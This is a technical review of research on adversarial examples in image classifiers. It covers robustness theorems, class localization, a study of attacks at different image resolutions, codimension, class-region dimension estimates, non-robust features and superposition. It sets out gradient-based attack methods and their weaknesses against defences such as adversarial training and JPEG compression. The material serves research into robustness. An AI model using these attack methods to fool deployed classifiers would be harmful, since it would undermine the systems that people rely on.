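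In one example on the unit sphere, a flat boundary robustly separates two classes, although the earlier theorem seems to make adversarial examples unavoidable there. One class lies within 0.1 radians of a chosen point, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density rises without limit towards the chosen point, so its U is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. High dimension helps the defender here because it places nearly all of the second class almost at right angles to the chosen point. A boundary at 0.8 radians is therefore about 0.7 radians or more from nearly every member of both classes.

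Pal and colleagues argue that real image classes are probably localized, because people classify images accurately and resist small perturbations. Localization is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, so if human vision is one, the classes of images people recognise must be localized. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because robustness here means resisting the worst perturbation of a given size, and nobody can compute a person's gradient to search for that perturbation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localization directly by estimating the volumes that image classes occupy.

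### What the theorems still rule out

Pal and colleagues emphasise that their results do not contradict the earlier theorems. If a class is spread over a sphere or cube without extreme peaks in density, most of its members have adversarial examples, whatever the model. Their own necessary condition also rules out a robust classifier for equally common classes unless all of them are localized. But these results do not show that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable. For localized classes, whether they can be avoided depends on how well separated the classes are at the perturbation size in question.

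Even if a robust classifier exists, engineers may not be able to find it. Pal and colleagues' general proof assumes that the sets containing the classes are known, and does not show how to learn them from examples. They also construct a practical classifier for data near flat, low-dimensional surfaces. It expresses an image as a combination of training images and uses their labels to classify it. On handwritten digits, it could guarantee correct answers for some perturbations that defeated randomized smoothing, a standard defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, though smoothing also gave guarantees for perturbations that this classifier did not cover.

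Gilmer and colleagues found that training on their spheres can even lead away from a robust solution. In one run, they started the quadratic network with every coefficient in the correct range, so it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. Training lowered its average loss on test points, but after 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples.

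## Measurements on real images at different resolutions

The theorems don't establish whether real image classes are localized or whether networks become easier to attack as images gain pixels. Only measurements can answer these questions, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues investigated both in a June 2026 study.

Small images of digits differ from large photographs in content as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. To keep the content the same, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank each large picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The number of values per image, n, grows 39-fold over this range, from 12,288 to 480,000.

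### 192 networks at four image sizes

The measurements cover three image sets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator that made each picture.

The experiments covered four architectures. Three were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50. The fourth was a small classifier attached to CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, with CLIP's parameters kept fixed. Each architecture was tested with ordinary training and with each of three defences: adversarial training (further training on attacked images), JPEG compression before classification, and denoising before classification. Across three image sets and four image sizes, this made 192 networks, each used with only one size.

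The attack moved a picture in small steps along the gradient and stopped as soon as the label was wrong, after at most 5,000 steps. The researchers tuned the step size to keep perturbations small. For each network, they then found the mean squared error within which 90% of the attacks on correctly classified pictures succeeded. These are the figures for the most robust network at each size:

| Pixels a side | n | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
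|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 128 | 49,152 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 256 | 196,608 | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 400 | 480,000 | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ |

As resolution increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the error needed fell about 15-fold for VegSeed, sixfold for Food-30 and 23-fold for ResynthDB. It also fell at other success rates.

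The size of the fall depends on which networks we compare, because the most robust one changes from row to row. On VegSeed, an adversarially trained EfficientNet did unusually well at 64 pixels, while the error for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which came first at the other three sizes, fell only about sixfold. On ResynthDB, the error fell much more steeply for some individual networks than it did when comparing the best network at each size. The adversarially trained MobileNet that came first at 64 pixels needed about 340 times less error at 400. The results were most regular on Food-30, where the error fell at every step for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence, by a factor of between 5 and 28 overall.

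At 400 pixels, the ResynthDB figure corresponds to a root-mean-square change of less than half a grey level. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round many such changes away. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect of dimension may be stronger on ResynthDB because the cues that distinguish one generator from another are weak.

A network that is easier to attack can still make fewer mistakes. Networks for larger pictures were usually more accurate on unperturbed pictures, so under very small perturbations they could still get more pictures right than networks for smaller ones.

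### Whether image classes are localized

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. To test whether real classes are localized, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put a box around each class and estimated its volume.

A box with its edges along the pixel axes would be far too roomy, because neighbouring pixels vary together. They lined it up with the principal components instead, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. If pictures in a class differ a lot in overall brightness but little in fine detail, their box is long in a few directions and thin in thousands of others. The volume is the product of all n edges, and the rate of localization is

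$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{n}$$

The typical length of an edge (the geometric mean) is then e^(−λ).

This only works with more pictures than dimensions. With fewer, the sample does not vary at all in some directions, so the box has no volume. A 96 by 96 colour picture already has 27,648 values, while a VegSeed class has 300 pictures. The researchers therefore limited the test to pictures of 32 to 96 pixels a side. They also made between 36 and 100 altered copies of each picture, by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, until every class had at least 30,000.

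The average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, the typical edge therefore shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Boxes around whole image sets were larger than those around single classes, but their λ values were also well above zero.

In high dimensions, Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees adversarial examples only if π times the mean squared error is greater than λ. For the largest error in the table above, this product is 0.002, while the smallest λ reported for any class is 0.66. The lower bound on the probability is therefore far below zero and gives no information. Even for the class with the smallest λ, an attack would have to change the values by a root-mean-square of nearly half the full range for the bound to guarantee adversarial examples.

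The estimates of λ are rough. Altered copies are not new members of a class, and a seed photographed in another way could lie outside the box, so the true volume may be larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample. But the method does not show localization in every set of images. By a rough calculation, uniform random images would give a negative λ, because a box tilted against the cube's axes has to be wider than the cube to hold them. It would also take an enormous error in the volumes to close the gap between 0.002 and 0.66.

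A robust classifier would also need well-separated classes, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to test for this separation on real images. Their networks became more vulnerable as image size increased, although the theorem does not predict this. The researchers leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks themselves.

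### Mean squared error or Euclidean norm

The table shows less distortion at higher resolution because it uses the mean squared error. In the Euclidean norm, the trend for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30 is the opposite:

| Pixels a side | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 | 2.71 |
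| 256 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 | 5.22 |

The error per value fell by a factor of 5.6, but there were 39 times as many values. The Euclidean norm rises whenever the mean squared error falls by less than a factor of 39, and it rose for all 16 combinations on Food-30. On ResynthDB, the mean squared error fell by more than a factor of 39 for every version of ResNet-50, so the attacks became smaller by both measures. With ordinary training, for example, the Euclidean norm fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

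When a picture is shown at a fixed size, the mean squared error of a perturbation is a better guide to what a viewer sees than its Euclidean norm. Suppose we replace every pixel of a picture with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, enlarge the perturbation in the same way, and display the result at the original width. The perturbation looks exactly as it did before, and its mean squared error and maximum norm are unchanged, but its Euclidean norm has doubled. Measured by mean squared error, the attacks on Food-30 became fainter.

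Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reach the same scaling from the signal-to-noise ratio. An attacker's Euclidean budget has to grow like √n to keep the ratio of the picture's norm to the perturbation's norm constant. They add that finding a norm that truly reflects human perception would be a project in its own right. For instance, the mean squared error ignores how fine a pattern is, and a 400-pixel picture can hold much finer patterns than a 64-pixel one.

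The Euclidean norm is more useful for comparing the measurements with theory. The distance in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is the same for any n if U is held fixed, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result for random weights also implies a constant Euclidean distance. Both predict that the mean squared error falls like 1/n, which is a 39-fold fall here. In Tanay and Griffin's linear model on enlarged digits, the error barely fell. In the most robust networks of 2026 it fell 6-fold to 23-fold, which is between the two, so the size of the fall does not single out either explanation.

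### Attacks towards a chosen label

An attacker may want one particular wrong label, such as "pumpkin" for a picture of a gourd seed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to this case. If the region for the chosen label fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker has to go farther by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

in the Euclidean norm. For V₀ = 1/15 the extra distance is 0.93, whatever n is, so the extra change per pixel becomes negligible as n grows. The proof still needs a limit on U, however, and the localization of real classes empties this guarantee too.

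On VegSeed, the mean squared error needed to produce a chosen label, averaged over labels, was 3.8 times that of an unrestricted attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30, this ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it started at 3.5, fell at first, and ended at 3.9, which the researchers attribute to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. For the hardest label, the ratio never exceeded 6.5, which corresponds to a perturbation about 2.5 times as long as the unrestricted attack's.

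Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also point out that the absolute difference between the two errors shrank on every image set. This is weaker evidence, since the difference would shrink even if a chosen label always required an error four times as large.

### What else changes with resolution

The classifier built on CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network always receives 150,528 values. Yet on Food-30, with ordinary training, the mean squared error needed to fool the classifier fell more than sixfold as picture width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. If the attack acts before the resizing, a larger picture gives the attacker more freedom. A 64-pixel picture has only 12,288 values to change, and enlarging it to 224 pixels turns any perturbation into a smooth, coarse pattern.

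*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) isolates this effect. The network is a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Its score is meant to flag pictures unlike those it was trained on. The network needs inputs of 224 or 384 pixels a side, so the researchers enlarged 32-pixel CIFAR pictures to fit. They attacked the pictures either before or after enlarging them. The small pictures were harder to perturb, although the network and its input size were the same.

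Fawzi and colleagues' formula for attackers limited to a random set of directions gives a rough estimate of this effect. It predicts that an attack through 12,288 of 150,528 directions needs about 12 times the mean squared error of an unrestricted one. Attacks on the undefended CLIP classifier needed 3.6 times as much at 64 pixels as at 256. The measured increase may be smaller because networks respond more strongly to smooth patterns than to random directions.

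The size of the training pictures also matters. Networks for ImageNet usually learn from pictures about 224 pixels a side, so they may be better prepared for some sizes than for others. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested networks adversarially trained at 224 pixels on sizes from 192 to 384, without retraining. Against perturbations with a maximum norm of 4/255, all of them were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. The largest convolutional network classified 56.1% of attacked pictures correctly at 224 pixels and 57.3% at 256.

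Most of this gain came from better accuracy on unaltered pictures, which rose from 75.9% to 76.9%. At both sizes, about 74% of the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack were still classified correctly after it. When the researchers doubled the budget to 8/255, robust accuracy at 320 pixels was 2.5 points lower than at 224. Higher resolution gives the network more detail and the attacker more pixels to change, and for these networks the two effects nearly cancelled at moderate budgets.

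The adversarial training in the 2026 study may also have become weaker as the pictures grew. The training attacks took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had a Euclidean length of 0.01, as is usual for this type of attack, no training perturbation was longer than 2 at any resolution. The root-mean-square change was then at most 4.6 grey levels at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. This could explain part of the fall for the adversarially trained networks, though not the fall for undefended ones.

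All these figures are also upper bounds, because an attack shows that a perturbation of a certain size is enough, but a smaller one may exist. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) states that finding the smallest one is computationally infeasible. If an attack works less well at one resolution than at another, the comparison is biased. JPEG compression is a particular concern because it rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack can therefore fail on a network that is not robust, which may be why CLIP with JPEG compression came first on ResynthDB at 400 pixels.

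### Other tests of input size

Haldar and colleagues also scaled ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches to 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side and trained a ResNet-18 at each size, averaging over 30 runs. The networks reached about 99% accuracy at every size, but those trained on larger pictures were more vulnerable to attacks with the same maximum norm. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed. One method gave 20.9 at 64 pixels and 22.8 at 320, while n grew 25-fold. The 2026 study apparently trained only one network for each combination, so these repeated runs are a useful check on its main result.

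*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports less consistent results for ImageNet pictures of 56, 112 and 224 pixels a side. Without a defence, any differences between sizes could have come from randomness in the attacks. With JPEG compression or a smoothing method, larger pictures were more robust to small perturbations, but accuracy on them dropped faster as the perturbations grew. Shafahi and colleagues mention that in 2018 other researchers broke defences based on compression and similar input changes, so these results may not hold against a stronger attacker.

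Enlarging a picture by copying its pixels increases the number of values without adding detail. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits this way, to 56 and 112 pixels a side, the Euclidean norm of the perturbations that their adversarially trained networks tolerated grew in proportion to the side length.

On Food-30, the image side grew 6.25-fold, from 64 to 400 pixels, but the Euclidean norm for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 grew only 2.6-fold, to 5.2. If it had grown as it did for the networks for enlarged digits, it would have reached about 12. One possible reason is that larger photographs contain detail that copied pixels do not, and a network may come to depend on faint detail that is easy to alter. Another is that the adversarial training was weaker at large sizes. The study does not separate the two.

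Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures in the same way, up to 256 pixels a side, and gave all their networks the same number of parameters. The networks became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as the pictures grew, but their accuracy on unaltered pictures was the same at every size.

They then tested images with real fine detail, using about 80,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into 12 broad classes, at 256 pixels a side and at smaller sizes. Vulnerability again grew with n, but adversarial training achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. Shrinking images makes attacks harder, but it also removes detail that a well-trained network can use.

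Haldar and colleagues added dimensions that contain no information by putting a border around handwritten digits, the same grey in every training picture. A border three pixels wide increases n from 784 to 1,156. The Euclidean norm is a fairer measure of perturbation size here than the mean squared error, because averaging over a blank border makes any change to the digit look smaller. As the border widened, the perturbation length needed to make the networks misclassify a digit fell and then levelled off, although a classifier that ignored the border would have been exactly as robust as before.

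## Directions in which the training data do not vary

When Haldar and colleagues put a plain grey border around handwritten digits, their networks became easier to attack, although the border contained no information. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Every border pixel has the same value g in every training picture, so the border adds the same amount to every training picture's score, namely g times the sum of the border weights. The classifier's constant b can cancel that amount, so many different sets of border weights give identical answers on the training pictures.

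Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. The border pixels in each training image all have the same value, so training changes their weights equally and leaves the random differences the weights had at the start. A border three pixels wide has 372 pixels. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ, an attacker can use them to shift the score by about 19εσ with a perturbation of Euclidean norm ε confined to the border.

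Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. Several researchers have proposed that training determines a network's answers along those few directions and only loosely constrains them along the others.

### Balls around the training examples

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, treat each class as a smooth d-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space and call n − d the codimension. A classifier resists perturbations of Euclidean norm at most ε if it gives the right label everywhere within ε of each surface. The points within ε of a surface form a tube around it, which has all n dimensions even if the surface has only two. A network can classify every point on the surface correctly and still misclassify much of the tube.

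Adversarial training tries to correct this. If it succeeds completely, the network gives the right label in a ball of radius ε around each example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that such balls may cover very little of the tube. Suppose there are N examples on a surface with d-dimensional volume V (its area, if d is 2), and ε is small enough that the tube does not run into itself. The balls then cover at most this share of the tube:

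$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\Gamma\left(\frac{n-d}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{n}{2}+1\right)}\cdot\frac{N\varepsilon^d}{V}$$

For d = 2, the first fraction is 2π/n. One of their experiments used flat squares 20 units wide, each with 225 examples in a grid, and ε = 1. The balls cover each square completely but fill at most 3.5/n of the tube. That is 35% in 10 dimensions, 3.5% in 100 and 0.0023% in 150,528.

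The share is so small because most of a high-dimensional volume lies near its surface, so a typical point in the tube is almost a full distance ε from the square. A ball reaches such a point only if its centre is almost directly underneath. At a codimension of 500, a ball covers points in the outer half of the tube's volume only if they are within about 0.05 units sideways of its centre, while neighbouring examples are 1.4 units apart. Surfaces with more dimensions are even harder to cover. For d = 43, the highest neighbour-based estimate for ImageNet, doubling the codimension divides the bound by about three million if ε and V stay the same.

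This theorem limits only what adversarial training guarantees. A network may still classify points outside the balls correctly, depending on how the learning method generalizes beyond the training examples.

Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, works well in this setting. If all the training examples have the value zero in some direction, moving an image from zero by t in that direction adds t² to its squared distance from every example. The closest example stays the closest, so the label does not change. For the same reason, changes in a uniform border do not affect this classifier. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct a case in which a method guaranteed to be right only inside the balls around the training examples needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier for the same robustness.

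### Tests with circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two concentric circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension to vary the codimension without changing the task. They trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle and averaged the results over 20 runs. Robustness to gradient attacks fell steadily as they added dimensions, even though the added coordinates were zero for every data point.

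On the flat squares, networks adversarially trained with ε = 1 still had adversarial examples at distances below 1, and these distances shrank as the codimension grew. Increasing the number of training examples from 450 to 6,498 made the networks more robust, but still less so than a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only the original 450 and made no errors under attack.

These experiments support the idea that networks respond to directions in which the data never vary. A further test looked at the directions of the perturbations themselves, but it provides weaker evidence than it appears to. For the circles, the researchers measured how many perturbations came within 10 degrees of being perpendicular to the data. The last column below gives the proportion expected if the directions were random.

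| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In high dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle, so the last two rows are not evidence that attacks tend to follow directions in which the training data do not vary. In the first row, the only perpendicular direction leads towards or away from the other circle, so any attack should follow it.

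Results on digits are also mixed. A nearest-neighbour classifier was 78% accurate on perturbed digits for which an adversarially trained network's accuracy was zero, but that attack was designed for networks. An attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool the classifier, and some of the resulting digits began to look like the wrong digit to people too.

Directions in which the training data do not vary cannot explain every adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues restricted their attack to the sphere that contained the data, and it still found errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute these errors to having too few training points for a 499-dimensional surface. Salvatore and colleagues cite work by Stutz and colleagues that also found adversarial examples on the surface where the data lie.

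### When the data vary in many ways

The nearest-neighbour classifier does well when the codimension is high and the examples densely cover the surface they lie on, but badly when the surface itself has many dimensions. In *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2021) study a search system that ranks stored items by distance from a query. They show by theory and experiment that as the intrinsic dimension of the data rises, an attacker needs a smaller perturbation to change the ranking.

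Among a million uniform random images, whose intrinsic dimension is n, the nearest to a query is only about 1.1 units closer than a typical one, whatever n is. To make a typical image the nearest, an attacker has to move the query by roughly that amount in the best direction. This is 5% of the distance to a typical image at n = 3,072 and 0.7% at n = 150,528.

The training data vary along only some of the n dimensions of image space. When there are many such directions, the examples are sparse and the distances between them are similar. Along the many directions in which the data do not vary, training leaves a network's output undetermined. If photographs have only a few dozen dimensions, the directions without variation outnumber those with it by thousands to one.

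### Sampling a network's idea of a cat

In a March 2026 preprint, Salvatore and colleagues studied the empty directions by examining the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, which in most experiments meant a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class, though "class region" is a plainer name.

The search for a sample from the "cat" region starts with an image of uniform random noise. It repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the network's probability for "cat" fastest, and resets any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. It stops when the probability passes 0.9. Each further sample starts from new noise.

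They estimated the dimension of these samples with two methods. One is the two-nearest-neighbour method that they also applied to real pictures. The other, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along their principal components:

$$\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots+\lambda_n^2}$$

This ratio is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and n if they vary equally in all of them.

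A standard network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 94.78% of ordinary images correctly but none of the attacked ones. The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for this network and about 10 for real images of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for real photographs.

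CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, produced similarly high estimates, and they were as high for a line of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's class region fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of n. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes, the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid averages about

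$$\frac{n-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right)^2$$

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which contributes 1/6. In a simulation with n = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

Even the smaller figure is a distance of about 7, which is four times the Euclidean norm of an 8/255 change to every value. The ellipsoid therefore shows a trend but does not explain why actual adversarial perturbations are so small.

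Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the more robust ones generally had class regions of lower estimated dimension, with participation ratios as low as about 250. The search also had to move the noise farther to reach those regions. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the estimated dimension rose. When the search started from real images, the distances were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in much the same order.

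The samples from standard networks look like noise to people, as do those from a network with 43% robust accuracy, whose class regions had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. Some samples from the network with 71% robust accuracy look like a horse, a dog or a deer. These came from the regions with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140.

### What the dimension estimates measure

In a blog post published with code, a critic argues that the study's choice of methods produced much of the gap between 3,060 and 10. One objection is that a person shown a cat under any very faint noise still sees a cat. Since the noise can change every value independently, the set of images that people call cats also has all n dimensions.

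In the strict sense, every class region of any network whose probabilities change continuously also has n dimensions, because if an image gets a probability above 0.9, so do all the images in some small n-dimensional ball around it. The estimates therefore describe how widely a sample of images spreads, which depends on the images included.

Faint noise barely changes the participation ratio. Suppose 32 by 32 images vary equally in ten directions, with an overall standard deviation of 0.25 per value. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every value raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.3.

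Strong noise around the object has a much larger effect. If the cat occupies a quarter of the picture and uniform noise fills the rest, the same calculation gives about 230. People can still call this a cat if they can see the cat. By adding noise in ways like this, the critic raised both estimates for the human set to roughly 250, which is close to the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

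The critic also points out that dimension and volume are different. A ball with a radius of 0.001 has all 3,072 dimensions but is far from almost every image. Similarly, with R = 1, the ellipsoid formula gives an expected squared distance of about 470 even when d equals n. This distance becomes small in the simulation only because the half-axes there are 6 to 30 units long, which makes the ellipsoid comparable in size to the whole cube. Conversely, a region made of thin threads or scattered specks could come close to every image and have almost no volume.

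A third problem is that the participation ratio fell to about 3, and the neighbour estimate to about 13, when the critic started the search from images of a single colour. The critic does not believe these figures either, but they show how strongly the result depends on the method.

This dependence arises because uniform noise varies equally in all directions, and if the search moves the noise only slightly, the samples keep that variation. A million samples of pure noise with 3,072 values have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 3,060 from a million samples. With 150,528 values, a million samples of pure noise give about 131,000, close to the result for ResNet-50. The estimates for standard networks are therefore indistinguishable from the dimension of the starting noise.

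This also weakens the comparison of the 18 networks. The search has to move farther on a robust network, which replaces more of the original noise and lowers the estimated dimension. Distance and estimated dimension therefore partly measure the same thing, so their correlation is not independent confirmation of the theory.

The distances do not depend on any dimension estimate. They show that a small change to almost any noise image can make a standard network label it "cat" with high confidence, and that this is harder with robust networks. Nearly all of the cube looks like static to people, and a classifier with ten labels and no option to reject an image must give at least one label to a tenth or more of it. The claim that machine and human categories differ by thousands of dimensions, and therefore by an exponential factor in volume, remains unproven.

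### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations are connected with the classes they imitate, which would not be so if a network's answers away from the data were arbitrary. In their view, ordinary datasets contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks learn these patterns because they raise accuracy, but people do not use them.

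Their best-known experiment tests this by relabelling altered images. The researchers slightly perturb a training picture of a dog until a standard network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat" and add it to a new training set. They do the same with the other pictures, giving each its own wrong label. To a person, the new set looks obviously mislabelled. They train a second network only on this set, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

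The second network classified real pictures well; *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) gives its accuracy as 88%. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in real pictures of cats, because the second network would have learned nothing about real cats from meaningless quirks of the first.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises a second set of experiments, in which researchers built training pictures from the internal representations of robust networks. Networks trained on these pictures in the ordinary way also became somewhat robust. This suggests that vulnerability depends partly on what the training data contain.

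The theory has a precise definition, which Goh (2019) sets out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A feature is a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if f(x) correlates with y. Its usefulness under attack is

$$E\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]$$

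which is the average of y f(x + δ) when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each image.

Suppose a linear feature measures an image's position along one principal component, and the data have a standard deviation of s in that direction. The feature must divide the position by s to have a variance of one, so an attacker who moves the image by ε can reduce the feature's usefulness by ε/s. If the feature's correlation with the label is 0.5 before the attack and ε is 0.5, the usefulness under attack is 0.4 when s is 5. When s is 0.1, it falls to −4.5, which means the feature favours the wrong label.

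The most fragile useful features lie in directions in which the images vary enough for the network to learn a pattern, but not so much that a small perturbation is negligible by comparison. The two explanations differ on whether the network responds in those directions because training did not determine its response or because it learned a real correlation.

The definition does not mention people. Ilyas and colleagues call the patterns brittle and therefore incomprehensible to humans, but the second claim follows only if people are insensitive to changes of size ε. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, suggests that people may be insensitive to such changes because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because they cannot grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image.

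### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The relabelling result has another possible explanation. A perturbation that pushes a dog towards "cat" might also add a faint trace of ordinary, robust cat features, such as the shape of an ear. The second network could learn from these traces, since nothing else in the picture reliably predicts the new label. Goh tested this and found that such leakage accounts for an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of the 88%. The true contribution could be larger, but most of the accuracy has not been traced to robust features.

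Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepts that some perturbations contain predictive patterns but denies that all do. He shows how to construct adversarial examples that are faults of one classifier and reflect no property of the data. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same network. The relabelling experiment shows that the perturbations found by a standard attack contain predictive patterns, but not that removing these patterns would remove every adversarial example.

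Salvatore and colleagues object that predictive patterns alone would not explain why a robust network's class regions lose dimensions throughout, rather than only the directions of certain patterns. Their objection relies on the accuracy of their dimension estimates, which depend on the noise at the start of the search.

### More features than dimensions

More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. Those who study networks' inner workings often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in its activation space. In a layer with m units, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the layer can store more than m features if their directions overlap somewhat. This is called superposition. It works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once, so the overlaps cause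 little interference.

An attacker can make many features active at once. Suppose 100 features have random directions in a layer of 20 dimensions, and the attacker can change the strength of each by at most ε. Changing one chosen feature directly raises its reading by ε. Strengthening or weakening each of the other 99 to raise the same reading adds about 18ε, because their directions overlap with that of the chosen feature. These small contributions add up as they do in a weighted sum of pixels.

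In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, because networks tend to store more features when each is active less often. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension, but it dipped where pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored.

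They argue that this also explains why perturbations look like noise. The attacker changes many features that have nothing in common except an accidental overlap with the target, so their sum has no recognisable subject. They suggest that the second network in the relabelling experiment learns from perturbations because these are mixtures of useful features.

The evidence from a real image network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different levels of robustness. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which would be expected if these networks contained less superposition, but activations that varied in fewer ways for any other reason would also be easier to reconstruct. In the last stage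 of the network, a many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network and measure what happens to its robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make more specific predictions. In a simple task, a linear network has to find which of k classes has the most evidence in its input after squeezing the input through m dimensions. If W is the matrix that does the squeezing, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the original class and the target class, the best perturbation of a given Euclidean norm points along

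$$W^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

A standard search found attacks whose directions closely matched the one given by this formula. The cosine between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In this task, an altered input counts as adversarial only if its true class, recalculated after the change, has not changed.

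The formula also gives a reason why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks that arrange their features the same way have the same best perturbations, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. When the classes in the training data occurred independently, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when correlations in the data fixed the arrangement.

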